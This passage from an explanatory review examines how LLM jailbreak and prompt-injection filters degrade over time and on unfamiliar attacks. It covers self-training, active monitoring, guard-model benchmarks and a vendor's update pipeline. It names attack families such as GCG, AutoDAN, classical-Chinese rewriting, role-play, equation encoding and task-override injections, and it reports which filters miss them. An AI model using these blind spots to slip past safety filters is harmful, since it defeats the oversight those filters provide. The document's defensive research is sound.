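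The choice of filter mattered more than nine months of ageing. At a 1% false alarm rate, PromptGuard, a small ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks, while the frozen detector missed 2.0%. The comparison favours the frozen detector, which had trained on a month of prompts from the same sources. PromptGuard also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and the average jailbreak in *Do Anything Now* had 555, so the researchers had to cut long prompts into pieces. Still, a filter that a hospital downloads won't have trained on the hospital's prompts either, so the hospital would probably gain more from testing several filters on those prompts than from promptly updating a poor one.

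### How self-training works

In this test, self-training went as follows:

1. People label all the prompts from the first month, and the researchers train a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt from the following week as a jailbreak or harmless.
3. The researchers add these prompts to the training set and treat the labels as correct.
4. They train a new detector on everything collected so far and use it for the next week.

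After the first month nobody checks a label, yet the detector did as well as one retrained on human labels for every prompt.

A detector can improve by retraining on its own labels when new attacks resemble old ones. Many popular jailbreaks in 2023 shared stock phrases, such as "if you have understood" near the end. If a new jailbreak combines a familiar phrase with an unfamiliar story, the detector can label it correctly from the phrase, and retraining on that label teaches it to recognize the story. It can then catch a later variant that keeps the story but drops the phrase. Piet and colleagues found that the frozen detector's confidence on jailbreaks fell only gradually, which left time for a retrained detector to learn new features this way.

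In the experiments by Minnei and colleagues, self-training worsened the Windows malware detector, which had initially caught only 57% of new malware. The jailbreak detector made almost no errors at the start, so it had few to pass on through self-training.

Retraining on only the prompts the detector is least sure about saves computing time, but the detector then caught fewer jailbreaks than one that was never retrained. At a 1% false alarm rate, the never-retrained detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks. The self-trained detector caught 99.8% when retrained on all the data, 97.8% when retrained on the least certain half, and 96.8% on the least certain tenth. Picking uncertain examples worked well for malware because experts labelled them, but here the detector itself labelled the prompts it was most likely to get wrong.

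Cheaper models also gained much less from self-training, which matters to sites with weak hardware. The researchers tried TinyLlama, a model about a third of the size, and a version of the larger model in which they trained only a final classification layer. Detection rates are again at 1% false alarms:

| Model | Never retrained | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three billion parameters | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
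| TinyLlama | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Llama, final layer only | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With human labels, the small models matched the large ones. A site that can only run a small filter should therefore care more about where its labels come from than about model size.

Attacks are also far rarer at a real site than in this dataset, where one prompt in six is a jailbreak. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, the detector would wrongly label about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts as jailbreaks, which is few compared with the 3,900 real ones. In the example of 100,000 prompts with 100 attacks, it would mislabel about 100 harmless prompts, so about half of the prompts labeled as attacks in its new training data would be harmless. Piet and colleagues did not test a mix like this, and self-training could well fail on it. The live product in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) retrains more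 cautiously, only after a new threat is confirmed.

### Weekly, monthly or every two months

Starting from a month of human labels, detectors that self-trained monthly did as well as those that self-trained weekly. Both caught 99.7% of jailbreaks in the last month of data, even at a 0.1% false alarm rate.

A single week of human labels was not enough. The self-trained detector could no longer reach a false alarm rate of 0.1% at all, so the researchers compared update intervals at 1% and 0.3%. Every detector in this table started from one week of labelled prompts:

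| Retraining | Own labels, 1% false alarms | Own labels, 0.3% false alarms | Human labels, 1% false alarms | Human labels, 0.3% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 98.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Weekly | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Monthly | 96.7% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 96.3% | 95.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

A detector trained on only one week of attacks makes more mistakes on later ones, and self-training turns those mistakes into training data. Longer intervals between retraining make this worse because the same detector has to label prompts that are less like its training data. At a 1% false alarm rate, all three self-trained versions did worse than the detector that was not retrained. Human labels correct the mistakes, so detectors retrained on them were not lastingly affected by a weak start.

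The researchers ran each experiment once, so the ranking of the self-trained versions could partly be luck. The gap between training on human labels and training on the detector's own labels is more convincing because it appears at every interval, ranging from 2.5 to 4.2 points at a 0.3% false-alarm rate.

The human-label columns matter most for an isolated site. Waiting two months instead of one week worsened the results by at most 0.2 percentage points, so if someone else labels new attacks and sends in a retrained filter every month or two, the delay should do little harm against attacks that change this slowly. Labelling is a bigger problem. The dataset averages about 90 jailbreaks and 450 harmless prompts a week. A hospital could easily collect the harmless prompts but might wait years for 90 jailbreaks, so nearly all of its attack examples would have to come from outside.

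### Attacks unlike anything in the training data

The assumption that attacks drift slowly fails when attackers switch to a different technique. Piet and colleagues tested the retrained detector on two kinds of automated attack missing from their dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. GCG appends a string of text, usually gibberish, optimised to make the model comply. AutoDAN uses an automated search to write the jailbreak. The researchers made 24 GCG and 32 AutoDAN attacks and combined each with 50 harmful requests, which gave 1,200 GCG prompts and 1,600 AutoDAN prompts.

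The detector caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks in its own dataset, but only 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts. About three quarters of the prompts in each of these two groups worked, getting a harmful answer from the model.

Self-training would probably make this worse. If the detector catches 9% of the examples of a new attack, the other 91% enter the next training set labelled as harmless, and the new detector learns to let them through. Piet and colleagues did not test this, but they say self-training fails on completely new attacks.

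The main dataset left out automated attacks because they were less common, costly to run and required expertise. That was reasonable for 2023, but it is less so now that security researchers submit GCG-style automated attacks to 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for attacks on commercial models.

Examples from outside can help a great deal with attacks like these. In *SusFactor*, Silverstein, Golub and colleagues trained a small filter on about 69,000 prompts, 5% of them attacks from 0DIN. It missed 12.1% of the successful attacks in a public benchmark that includes GCG. A version trained without the 0DIN attacks missed 77.5%. Some of the increase may come from lower scores overall, since the threshold stayed at 0.5 in both tests. The experiment also compared training sets, not dates, so the 0DIN examples may have helped because they were varied, whether or not they were recent. Either way, the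 filter could not have gotten those examples by retraining on its own labels.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

Piet and colleagues designed a second method for new techniques, which they call active monitoring. It ignores the wording of a jailbreak and tests what the jailbreak does to a model:

1. A moderation tool checks the main model's answers, and only prompts that led to a harmful answer go any further.
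2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it. It got this right in 95% of cases.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the surrounding text, each about a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model that normally refuses all ten.
4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

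The last two steps are meant to separate universal jailbreaks from prompts that are merely harmful. Suppose a user asks for a violent story and the model writes one. Swapping in a request about computer crime will produce either a refusal or another violent story, so the count of different harms stays low, whereas a universal jailbreak produces most of the ten harms.

On the main dataset this method caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, at a 1% false alarm rate, and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. It was therefore worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks, but it was much better on the automated ones:

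| Attack | Retrained detector | Active monitoring | Active monitoring, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 9% | 40% | 51% |
| GCG | 12% | 59% | 79% |

Most of the remaining misses happened because the language model couldn't separate the request from nonsensical text. Active monitoring needs no training, and Piet and colleagues found that its performance stayed constant over the ten months.

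It starts only after the main model has given a harmful answer, so it can't replace an input filter. It is more useful for finding new attacks that people can then label and add to the filter's training data. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) uses a simpler form of the same idea. When the input check misses a jailbreak but the output check catches it, the system saves that jailbreak for the next update.

An air-gapped site could not copy the system as tested, because the system relied on two hosted services, OpenAI's moderation service and GPT-4o-mini, to separate the requests. The researchers chose the moderation service because it was more accurate than the several open-weight filters they compared it with, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Local replacements would probably miss more and raise more false alarms, though newer open-weight models may have closed some of that gap.

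### How much carries over to a filter installed today

The ten-month test covers only two of the five changes that make a filter outdated: new forms of attack and shifts in ordinary use. The researchers assigned harmful requests to jailbreaks at random, so harmful topics did not change over time. They also assumed that the correct label for a prompt never changes and that the main model stays the same. Replacing the main model may matter quite a lot. *Do Anything Now* reports that jailbreaks grew longer during 2023, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released more capable and more secure versions of ChatGPT. Attackers seem to have been responding to the new models, and a site that replaces its main model could see a similar jump in jailbreak length.

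All the jailbreaks in the test fit into a single message, and nearly all are universal. Piet and colleagues warn that attacks spread over several messages, or written for one particular request, may drift differently. The test also leaves out prompt injection, a serious omission for a hospital whose assistant reads incoming letters.

The simulation could bias the results in either direction. Popular jailbreaks recur for weeks, which makes retraining look good because a detector trained on one will encounter it again. But each jailbreak appears suddenly at its peak, without the low level of early use that would provide some warning in practice. The website could also list only jailbreaks that people were willing to publish.

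Independent evidence gives some support for slow drift among ordinary users. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) found in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages in WildChat stayed about the same over time. However, they didn't test a detector, and they counted any conversation with a toxic user message and a toxic answer as a successful jailbreak, which includes many plain harmful requests. Jailbreaks can also change completely in wording without becoming more complex.

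The most doubtful assumption is that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, describes attackers and defenders as evolving together. People trying to fool ChatGPT in 2023 had no reason to avoid the phrases this detector relied on, but someone who has downloaded a bank's open-weight filter has a reason to avoid the phrases that filter relies on. Attackers may also exploit automatic updates, since *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that corrupting a small share of the examples used in an update can damage the filter. The 5.5% miss rate is therefore better read as the effect of ordinary drift than as a forecast for a filter under deliberate attack.

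A real site would also struggle to hold the false alarm rate at 0.1%, because its staff have to set the threshold before they see next month's prompts. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal signals, with thresholds set on a tidy public set of harmless prompts. For one detector, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms gave between 12% and 27% on prompts from real users, depending on the model. Even with a well-chosen threshold, the false alarm rate can rise later. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware detector set to 0.1% reached 0.62% in one month.

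There seems to be no later test of this kind with dated jailbreaks. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2023 data as evidence that detectors degrade, and they group their own attacks by method rather than by date. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that usually needed only two update steps to reach its best result against each new wave of attacks, but the waves don't correspond to periods of time, so the result doesn't show how often a filter should be updated.

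The test could be repeated on newer data, but suitable data is hard to get. WildChat now extends well past 2023, though *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) ends its analysis at September 2024 because apparent automated use distorts the later records. Using the same cutoff would add about nine months of harmless prompts. JailbreakChat is no longer maintained, so newer attacks would have to come from another source. 0DIN's collection would be a natural choice because researchers submit new attacks every day, but it is proprietary.

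## Tests on attacks the filter has never seen

Many of the jailbreaks in the ten-month test resembled ones the detector had already learned from. Other tests disregard when attacks appeared and measure how much accuracy a filter loses on prompts unlike those in its training data. Some researchers test a released filter on public prompts and then on prompts they have just written. Others train their own filter without certain types of attack, then test it on those types. The losses are often large, but these tests can't measure how often a real site would encounter such unfamiliar prompts.

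### Ten guard models on newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open-weight guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as a research project. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

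These gaps are hard to compare because more than a third of the public prompts are harmless, against only ten of the 145 new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through will do much better on the public set even if it recognises new attacks just as well as old ones. The published figures allow a rough correction, assuming that each model handled the ten new harmless prompts as well as it handled harmless prompts in general:

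| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

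Qwen3Guard's drop is just as large after the correction, but Llama Guard's 26-point gap almost disappears. Llama Guard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets.

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how small this gap is. That seems wrong, since a filter that blocked every prompt would score about 62% on the public set and 93% on the new one, and look better than any of the ten models. The share of new attacks caught at a fixed false alarm rate would be a better guide. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard, but it also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts.

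Some of Granite's errors come from how the test parsed its output. Granite labeled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts safe, so most of its other errors on them were apparently outputs without a readable verdict. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A deployer can reduce such misses by blocking any prompt that the guard model doesn't clearly classify, but this also causes more false alarms.

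The new set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Young also wrote the new prompts to be difficult, so the test can't separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. One published example is a supposed supplier asking how to get access to a vendor database, which could be an honest question. Older attacks weren't easy to catch either. On average, the models missed 46% of a set of real jailbreaks collected in 2022 and 2023.

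### Benchmark prompts in the training data

Qwen3Guard's accuracy would also drop like this if its training data had contained some of the public prompts, a problem called contamination. Young raises this possibility but can't prove it, and a difference in style between the two sets of prompts could have the same effect.

Test sets sometimes contain prompts from a filter's training data. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) had hoped to test their Polish safety filter on a public benchmark, but dropped it after finding 899 of its 900 prompts in the filter's training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports overlap with its filter's training data in 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection set and 10.0% of another attack set.

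The effect on scores can be small, though. When *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* removed overlapping items from several other benchmarks, F1 changed by at most 0.017, but its check could not detect translated copies. Deployers usually can't run such a check because it requires the filter's training data, so a private set of test prompts is more useful to them.

A sharp drop in a filter's score from one test set to another doesn't prove contamination, because the second set may test for something the filter wasn't designed to detect. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI v2, a released prompt-injection detector, had a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and an F1 of zero on another set, and attributes this to memorisation. But the second set consists of plain requests for harmful content, not prompt injections, so the detector probably scored zero because the test was wrong for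 it.

### Withholding types of attack

Researchers who train the filter themselves know what it has seen. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, generated 5,441 prompts from templates and trained a small text classifier to detect the injections among them. The classifier labeled every prompt correctly in a random tenth of the training pool held out for testing. This test was easy because about 70% of its prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt.

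For the harder test, Akhi kept three types of attack out of the training data: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across three training runs. A filter that labelled every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%.

The classifier still caught every attack of the types it was trained on. Of the withheld types, it caught 88% of the split instructions but only 18% of the encoded attacks. ProtectAI v2, released in 2024, scored 93.6% on the same test without any training on Akhi's data, and it caught all the encoded attacks. Its training data probably covered more types. An attack can therefore be new to one filter but not to another, regardless of when it was first used.

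Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on a test of those two types from 66.7% to 96.5%. Larger training sets and larger models made no consistent difference. An isolated site might therefore be able to fix a serious gap in its filter with a few examples from outside.

The same 24 examples also caused many false alarms. On a separate set of harmless prompts containing encoded text, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 9%. The training data had no harmless prompts with encoded text, so the classifier learned to treat encoding itself as an attack. SpamDam's classifier had a similar problem with ordinary messages.

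In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) withheld whole datasets from training instead of attack types. The study combined 18 datasets, about 105,000 prompts, and trained classifiers on a language model's internal signals. It measured them by AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless prompt. With Llama 3.1, AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was withheld. Across four language models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

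Fomin found that a simple classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a filter can label a prompt correctly just by recognising its dataset. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap between results on familiar and withheld datasets. Results also varied widely between models. On one withheld attack set, the classifier for Llama caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the one for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

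Other defences also did much worse on new techniques. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested existing prompt-injection defences first on known techniques, then with new techniques added, and finally with attacks and legitimate tasks mixed in the same prompt. PromptArmor, the steadiest of these defences, missed 3.7%, 12% and 35% of attacks in the three tests. DataSentinel missed none of the known attacks but 55% in the second test, where it also flagged 40% of harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues were introducing a competing defence, so they had a reason to choose attacks that the older defences handled badly.

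A filter that blocks one family of attacks well may not block another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one automated attack method got past an eight-billion-parameter guard model in 3% of attempts, while a second succeeded in 19%. The second method typically tried only 24 candidate prompts per target, compared with 720 for the first.

Some defences handle unfamiliar attacks almost as well as familiar ones. The detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) looks for attempts to extract an assistant's hidden instructions. It caught an average of 99.98% of attacks when each attack family in turn was left out of its training data, with no false alarms. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence inside the main model that rejected 96.4% of attacks after training only on plain harmful requests, almost the same rate as after training on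 all three attack families in the study. Neither result directly applies to a general guard model, because the first defence detects only one kind of attack and the second isn't a separate filter.

### Unfamiliar harmless prompts

Harmless prompts can be new to a filter too. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on an ordinary test set and five more designed to expose particular weaknesses. The best detector they trained had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary set, where it blocked 1.2% of harmless prompts. It blocked 31.4% of harmless prompts about security and related topics taken from public collections.

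Changing the threshold didn't solve this. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds, and the lowest false alarm rate they could reach on these prompts while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more averaged 22.6%. They selected the prompts by topic, so a filter on a hospital ward's clinical assistant should raise far fewer false alarms. A filter on an assistant for a bank's IT security team might have a rate closer to the one in the test.

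The effect of a new subject varied a lot. These are the results for DistilBERT, a smaller detector trained on the same data:

| Subject | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% |
| Computer code | 43.5% | 2.9% |

The legal figure varied widely between training runs. Still, a hospital that opened such an assistant to its lawyers could see a jump in false alarms. If it opened the assistant to programmers, the filter could miss more attacks without a jump in false alarms to signal the problem.

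Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with security vocabulary to the training data. On test prompts they had written in a similar style, the best detector's false alarm rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the prompts from public collections, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A vendor that tested this update only on prompts like the ones it had added would think the problem was fixed.

*PIDS-Bench* is less informative about new attacks. One of its sets contains disguised attacks, and the detectors caught nearly all of them, but the training data already included the same kinds of disguise.

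### Misses that receive very low scores

A site might hope that an outdated filter will at least be unsure about new attacks, so that staff can review the doubtful cases. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this with ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one public dataset, then kept that threshold for other kinds of input. These are the miss rates:

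| Detector | Original dataset | Jailbreaks | Documents with harmful content injected | Documents with a task override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 13.6% | 65.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 53.2% | 1.0% | 21.7% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 83.7% | 8.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |

A task override is an injected instruction that changes what the assistant does but contains nothing harmful in itself. The detectors were worst at catching these. However, they already missed more than half the attacks in the original dataset, so the change of input explains only part of the miss rate.

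Biswas measured how confident the detectors were on the attacks they missed:

S = (1/|M|) Σ (1 − p_i), summed over the missed attacks

Here M is the set of missed attacks and p_i is the detector's estimated probability that input i is an attack. S was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it. These high values are partly automatic, because a missed attack always scores below the threshold and the thresholds were very low. For the larger Prompt Guard the threshold was 0.004, so S had to exceed 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this, and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was below the threshold by a factor of two to thirty.

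Sending only uncertain prompts to reviewers would therefore find few of these attacks. This limits active learning, which worked well for malware by having experts label the least certain cases. Active learning may still help with gradual drift, since the jailbreak detector's confidence fell slowly in the ten-month test. For abrupt changes, staff would also need to review some prompts that the filter classifies as safe.

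A vendor's calibration figure gives little reassurance either. Calibration error measures how far a detector's scores differ from the actual frequency of attacks. For the larger Prompt Guard on documents with harmful content, it was 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a useless filter that scored every document zero would have an overall error of only about 0.07.

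Resetting the threshold didn't help with task overrides. At its original threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 40% of the harmless documents. When Biswas raised the threshold to cut this to 1%, the detector missed 99% of the overrides. A site with this problem needs a different or retrained filter.

Many of the missed attacks were real threats. About 41% of the document attacks worked on a seven-billion-parameter model with no other defence, and the ones the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

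### Why a gap in points is not a monthly rate

How much a filter loses at a real site depends on how many of the attacks there are new to it:

miss rate = (1 − q) × m_old + q × m_new

Here q is the share of attacks unlike the filter's training data, and m_old and m_new are the filter's miss rates on familiar and new attacks. By the rough estimates above, Qwen3Guard missed 9% of the harmful public prompts and 70% of the new ones. If 1% of a site's attacks were like Young's new prompts, the filter would miss just under 10% of all attacks. It would miss about 15% if that share were 10%, and about 40% if it were 50%.

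None of these studies measured q at a real site or how quickly it grows after installation. Young's new prompts have no arrival dates, and the attack types that Akhi withheld were not new to ProtectAI v2. Qwen3Guard's 57-point fall could therefore reflect a few months of change at a heavily attacked public service or many years at an isolated hospital. In the ten-month test, where attacks mostly changed gradually, the frozen detector's miss rate rose by only about five points.

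## What filters in production have met

Few companies publish what gets past their safety filters. The most detailed record comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a guard model to other organisations and put a new version into service on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, its staff identified 15 kinds of attack or harmful content that they needed to add to the filter. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, which Sangfor staff wrote with university researchers, describes these gaps and how the company closed them.

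### Fifteen gaps in one spring

Sangfor's filter is a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 200,000 Chinese and English records. The researchers give scores for six of the fifteen gaps. Three are jailbreak techniques: rewriting a request in classical Chinese, asking the model to play a role, and encoding the request as equations. The other three are harmful topics: false claims about which country a place belongs to, dangerous safety advice (such as switching on an exhaust fan during a gas leak), and help with gambling.

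Sangfor closed the six gaps one at a time, releasing a new version after each. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Threat, in order of update | Original version | Just before its own update | Latest version | Best of eight open-weight guard models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 |
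| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.2 | 84.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Requests as equations | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 78.4 |

Standard benchmarks would not have shown any of this. On six public benchmarks, the original version averaged 85.3 and the latest 86.8. On the six threats in the table, the average rose from 58.3 to 97.9. A customer who compared the two versions only on public benchmarks would have seen a 1.5-point improvement and might reasonably have skipped the update.

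Fixing one gap in the filter did little to close the others. Sangfor's first five updates together raised the filter's score on requests written as equations by only 11 points. The sixth, which trained it on such requests, raised the score by another 28. A vendor therefore can't count on general retraining to cover a threat that nobody has identified.

F1 also doesn't show whether a filter is missing harmful prompts or blocking harmless ones. The original version caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. Its F1 of 84.1 is only slightly better than the 80 or so that a filter would get by blocking every prompt in that test. On gambling, it caught 43% of the harmful prompts and blocked 18% of the harmless ones, so the problem there was mostly missed harmful prompts.

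### How new the threats really were

The low scores overstate how badly the filter did in general. Sangfor chose the six threats because the filter was failing on them, and took some of the test prompts from harmful traffic the filter had let through and harmless traffic it had wrongly blocked. The prompts are therefore harder than a random sample would be, though they can't all be ones the original version got wrong, since it caught 97% of the harmful role-play.

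Three further tests avoid most of this problem. They use published attacks based on the same three jailbreak techniques and contain only harmful prompts, so the miss rate can be calculated from F1. Between the original version and the latest, the miss rate fell from about 40% to 11% on classical-Chinese attacks, from about 30% to 6% on role-play attacks, and from about 44% to 14% on attacks written in formal logic. Sangfor had not trained on these prompts, so the filter seems to have learned the techniques and not just the wording of Sangfor's customers' traffic.

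However, researchers had published the role-play attack in 2023, the logic attack in 2025 and the classical-Chinese attack in February 2026. All three are older than the filter, so its failures on them are part of its initial miss rate and aren't evidence that it became outdated. Gambling and bad advice about gas leaks were new to this filter in April 2026, but they weren't new problems, and some competing models already handled them fairly well. Qwen3Guard's eight-billion-parameter version scored 93.4 on classical Chinese without Sangfor's update, 21 points above Sangfor's original version.

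None of the eight open-weight models scored above 27.1 on territorial claims. Sangfor's categories of harm follow the content rules of the country where the filter runs, and most guard models have no rule about such claims. A hospital elsewhere would not want a filter that blocks a question because it puts a Chinese city in the wrong country. The low scores are better described as the result of a difference in policy than of a new threat.

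Fifteen gaps in one spring is the rate at which gaps were found, and new threats may appear much more slowly. The difference matters for choosing an update interval, because gaps that existed at release should become rarer as staff find them, while new threats will keep coming. Three months of data can't show which of the two Sangfor was mostly dealing with.

### From a confirmed gap to a new version

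Sangfor's update process is largely automatic, with staff involved at the beginning and when something fails:

1. Staff confirm the gap and collect at least 30 examples. They learn of new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal attack exercises, recent papers and security forums. Harmful topics mostly come to light through customers, such as a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. A program also searches live traffic for clusters of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in the training data, and staff decide whether each cluster is harmful.
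2. Several language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless.
3. A checking program rejects malformed or wrongly labelled examples, using rules specific to the threat, and sends them back for repair.
4. The current filter classifies each remaining example eight times. The program keeps every example that the filter got wrong at least once or was unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. Between 50% and 70% of the batch survives.
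5. The system trains a fresh copy of the base Qwen model on the original data and everything kept from earlier rounds. It never continues from the previous version, so Sangfor can discard a bad round without any trace of it remaining.
6. The system tests the result. It approves a version for release if F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If F1 on the new threat is below 90, the system writes new training examples. Anything in between goes through a second stage of training, which penalises misses more than false alarms. After two failures, staff take over.

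The harmless examples in step 2 address a problem from Akhi's experiment, where 24 added attacks taught a classifier to treat encoded text as malicious. For a new harmful topic, every harmless example is also on that topic. The gambling batch, for instance, includes questions about how banks can detect illegal transfers. For a new jailbreak technique, most of the harmless examples are ordinary requests written in the new style. This seems to have worked, as the filter caught 98.9% of the harmful prompts after the gambling update and blocked only 1.5% of the harmless ones.

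Step 4 matters to any site that plans to retrain a filter on its own mistakes. When the researchers trained only on the examples the filter found hard, its F1 was 90.1 on gambling and 89.4 on role-play. When they included some easy examples, the scores were 98.6 and 98.4. The easy examples apparently keep the filter from forgetting what it already does well.

The release rule in step 6 compares each version only with the one before, so a filter could lose four points on the same threat in every round and still pass each time. That didn't happen here. The score on classical Chinese was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth. Still, a deployer who installs only every fourth or fifth version should compare the new one with the version it replaces, since the vendor won't have compared those two.

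A round took about 16 hours: two for staff to do the first step, five for generation, three for checking and six for training, on eight NVIDIA H100 graphics cards. Two of the six rounds needed the second training stage, which added about eight hours. Doing the same work by hand took staff between 40 and 90 hours per threat.

These times are measured from when staff start confirming a gap. The exposure window begins earlier, when somebody first uses the attack, and the researchers don't report the time between the two. It could easily be longer than the 16 hours, because the automatic search flags nothing until 30 similar conversations have accumulated.

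The process closed 14 of the 15 gaps. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that write the examples are weak. Staff took over that gap after two failed rounds. Hospitals whose patients speak less common languages can expect slower fixes for attacks in those languages. Sangfor's process also doesn't yet handle attacks spread over several messages.

An isolated hospital could not run this process itself, because it would need the graphics cards, a stock of more than 100,000 labelled requests and a replacement for GPT-5, one of the models that write the examples. It would also struggle to collect 30 examples of each new threat. Realistically, the vendor would have to find the gaps in other customers' traffic and send the hospital the finished filter.

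### What a slower team would leave open

Before Sangfor automated the work, its team could add at most three or four threats a month. At that rate, the team would have closed six to eight of the fifteen gaps between April and June if the period is counted as two months, as the researchers do, or nine to twelve if it is counted as three.

In general, if staff confirm a new gaps each month and can close c of them, the number still open after t months is:

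open gaps = (a − c) × t, when a is larger than c

Fifteen gaps in two months is an average of 7.5 a month. If a team closes three or four a month, its backlog grows by about four a month for as long as that pace continues. Even if no more gaps appeared, a team that started in April would close the last of the fifteen in late July at four a month, or at the end of August at three.

A backlog of nine gaps may be less than three times as bad as a backlog of three, because a sensible team fixes the most damaging gaps first. Sangfor's test sets suggest how much gaps vary in size. The researchers got 2,034 harmful test prompts from the territorial claims and 128 from the dangerous safety advice, which was rare in live traffic. Rare gaps can still be serious, and a hospital would probably want the safety advice gap fixed first.

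A site can also need fewer updates than there are threats, because each new version includes all the earlier fixes. A site that installed one update at the end of June would have received all fourteen fixes, but a gap that Sangfor closed in early April would have stayed open there for almost three months, plus whatever delay an air gap adds.

### A year of prompt injections on the web

Sangfor's record covers one spring and leaves out prompt injection. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period. It is a dataset of web pages that an AI browsing assistant read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, an AI search company. They started with about 1.1 million distinct pages that the assistant's filter had flagged or that contained one of 25 suspicious text patterns. Three language models each checked every page twice,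 and only 5.3% of pages got the four out of six votes needed to count as containing an injection.

After further checks, the researchers had 30,552 distinct injections with consistent labels. They dated each one by its first appearance and labelled it with a type, a place on the page and a goal. One combination might be an instruction to adopt a new role, placed in a forum comment, with the goal of extracting private data. The last column below is calculated from the other figures:

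| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | Combinations so far | New combinations per 1,000 injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 202 | 128 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 481 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 523 | 10 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 595 | 10 |
| July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 614 | 5 |

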